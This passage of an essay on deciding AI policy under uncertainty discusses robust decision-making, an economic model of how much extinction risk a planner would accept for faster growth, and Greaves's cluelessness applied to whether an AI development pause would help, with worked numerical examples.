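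Some planners avoid the problem by looking for options that do reasonably well in many possible futures, instead of the best option for one. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes this approach, called robust decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a stricter test, which is that policies should help even if the risk is negligible. The inspections fail this test because they lose 1 unit when *p* is zero. If they also prevented 2 units of ordinary fraud and hacking, they would pass, and no one would need a floor to justify them.

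The same reader asked whether policies should also be good if the risk is high. If the risk were 90 percent, inspections would still be better than doing nothing, but they would leave a 72 percent chance of catastrophe. The moratorium would then be better by 171 units. A government that considers only policies that are useful at zero risk in effect assumes that the top of the range is wrong.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

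The costs and benefits in that example are invented. Growiec and Prettner use an economic model to ask how high a chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With one, it grows by 30 percent a year if the AI's goals match humanity's, and everyone dies at once if they don't. The planner discounts future wellbeing at 3 percent a year and is indifferent when:

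chance of extinction = 1 − (value of the future without a takeover ÷ value of the future with a safe one)

The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | The same, if people start at 100 times subsistence |
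|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The middle column gives Growiec and Prettner's results. They consider a risk aversion above 1 realistic, so they conclude that the planner would usually refuse to build such AI unless it was almost completely safe. But their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which life has zero value in the model. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people would already have more than 99.5 percent of the greatest possible wellbeing, so growth could add almost nothing. The last column uses a starting consumption of 100 times subsistence, chosen only for illustration, which makes the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 1.5 about 22 times as high.

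These thresholds are for the chance of extinction *given* a takeover. Suppose a planner's range for that chance is 1 to 90 percent. A threshold of 0.28 percent lies below the whole range, so the planner should refuse whatever the true value is. A threshold of 6 or 45 percent lies inside it, so the range doesn't settle whether to refuse. A 1 percent floor is decisive only for someone whose threshold is below 1 percent. Well-informed people who agree about AI can still have different thresholds because they value growth differently.

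Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even at a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction at takeover. The calculation assumes that this payment removes the risk completely, but real spending on safety might reduce it only slightly or even increase it.

### When nobody can tell which way an action works

In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves examines choices whose long-run effects nobody can foresee. She thinks this uncertainty is harmless in some cases. Helping an old lady across the road might eventually lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might not helping her, and the two possibilities cancel out, as in Ord and colleagues' example of the dropped pencil.

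In her harder cases, which she calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think one action would have systematically better unforeseen effects and different reasons to think the other would, and it's unclear how to weigh them. Bed nets that protect children from malaria save lives, for example, but they may also change the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments for and against a larger population, and they aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

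Many proposals about AI look like this. A pause would give researchers more time to work on alignment. If it bound only the most careful companies, it could also hand the lead to careless ones. Suppose a pause would halve the risk if it worked as intended and otherwise raise it by 30 percent. If *q* is the chance that it works, the risk becomes:

risk with a pause = *p* × (1.3 − 0.8*q*)

The pause lowers the risk if *q* is above 37.5 percent. Someone whose credence in *q* ranges from 20 to 70 percent can't tell whether the pause would help. If *p* is 1 percent, the pause could raise the risk by 0.14 percentage points or lower it by 0.26. If *p* is 50 percent, it could raise the risk by 7 points or lower it by 13. A higher floor on *p* makes the decision more important but gives no information about *q*.

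People can also agree about *p* for reasons that support opposite policies. One person may put the risk at 5 percent because they expect a treaty to prevent most of it, and another because they think alignment is easy and a treaty pointless. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the related problem that AI risk has no natural baseline. The baseline for an asteroid is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product that people will buy.

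Greaves considers what a person with an imprecise credence may do in such a case. Under a liberal rule, or maximality, both pausing and not pausing are permissible. Under a restrictive rule, neither is, because each does worse than the other on some probability in the range. On a third view, it is indeterminate whether either is permissible. She finds this the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, but she isn't sure that the discomfort is rational. Governments face the same kind of choice when they consider going to war or raising taxes to pay for schools, and most people accept that someone must make a judgement and act on it.

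One way to do that is to settle on a best guess, such as 45 percent, the midpoint of the range. At that value, the pause would lower the risk by 6 percent of its original value. Greaves allows that choosing precise credences this way may turn out to be correct. But if the evidence doesn't favour 45 percent over 35 percent, at which the pause would do harm, then the conclusion that the pause would help rests on an arbitrary choice.

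*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes Greaves's distinction and argues that cluelessness affects even the cases she considers easy. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, makes a broader argument from unawareness, the fact that nobody has thought of many of an action's consequences. By contrast, *Defusing Cluelessness with Degrees of Justification* denies that maximality is the only test of whether an action's likely outcomes justify it. It argues that the edges of a probability range are vague, so an action that is harmful only under probabilities near an edge may be better justified than one that is harmful under probabilities in the middle.

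That answer can help in the case of the pause. If a closer study of past agreements showed that values of *q* below 37.5 percent were barely plausible, the case for a pause would become much stronger even if *p* stayed the same. The benefit of finding out whether a pause would work is proportional to *p*, so it is fifty times as large when *p* is 50 percent as when *p* is 1 percent.
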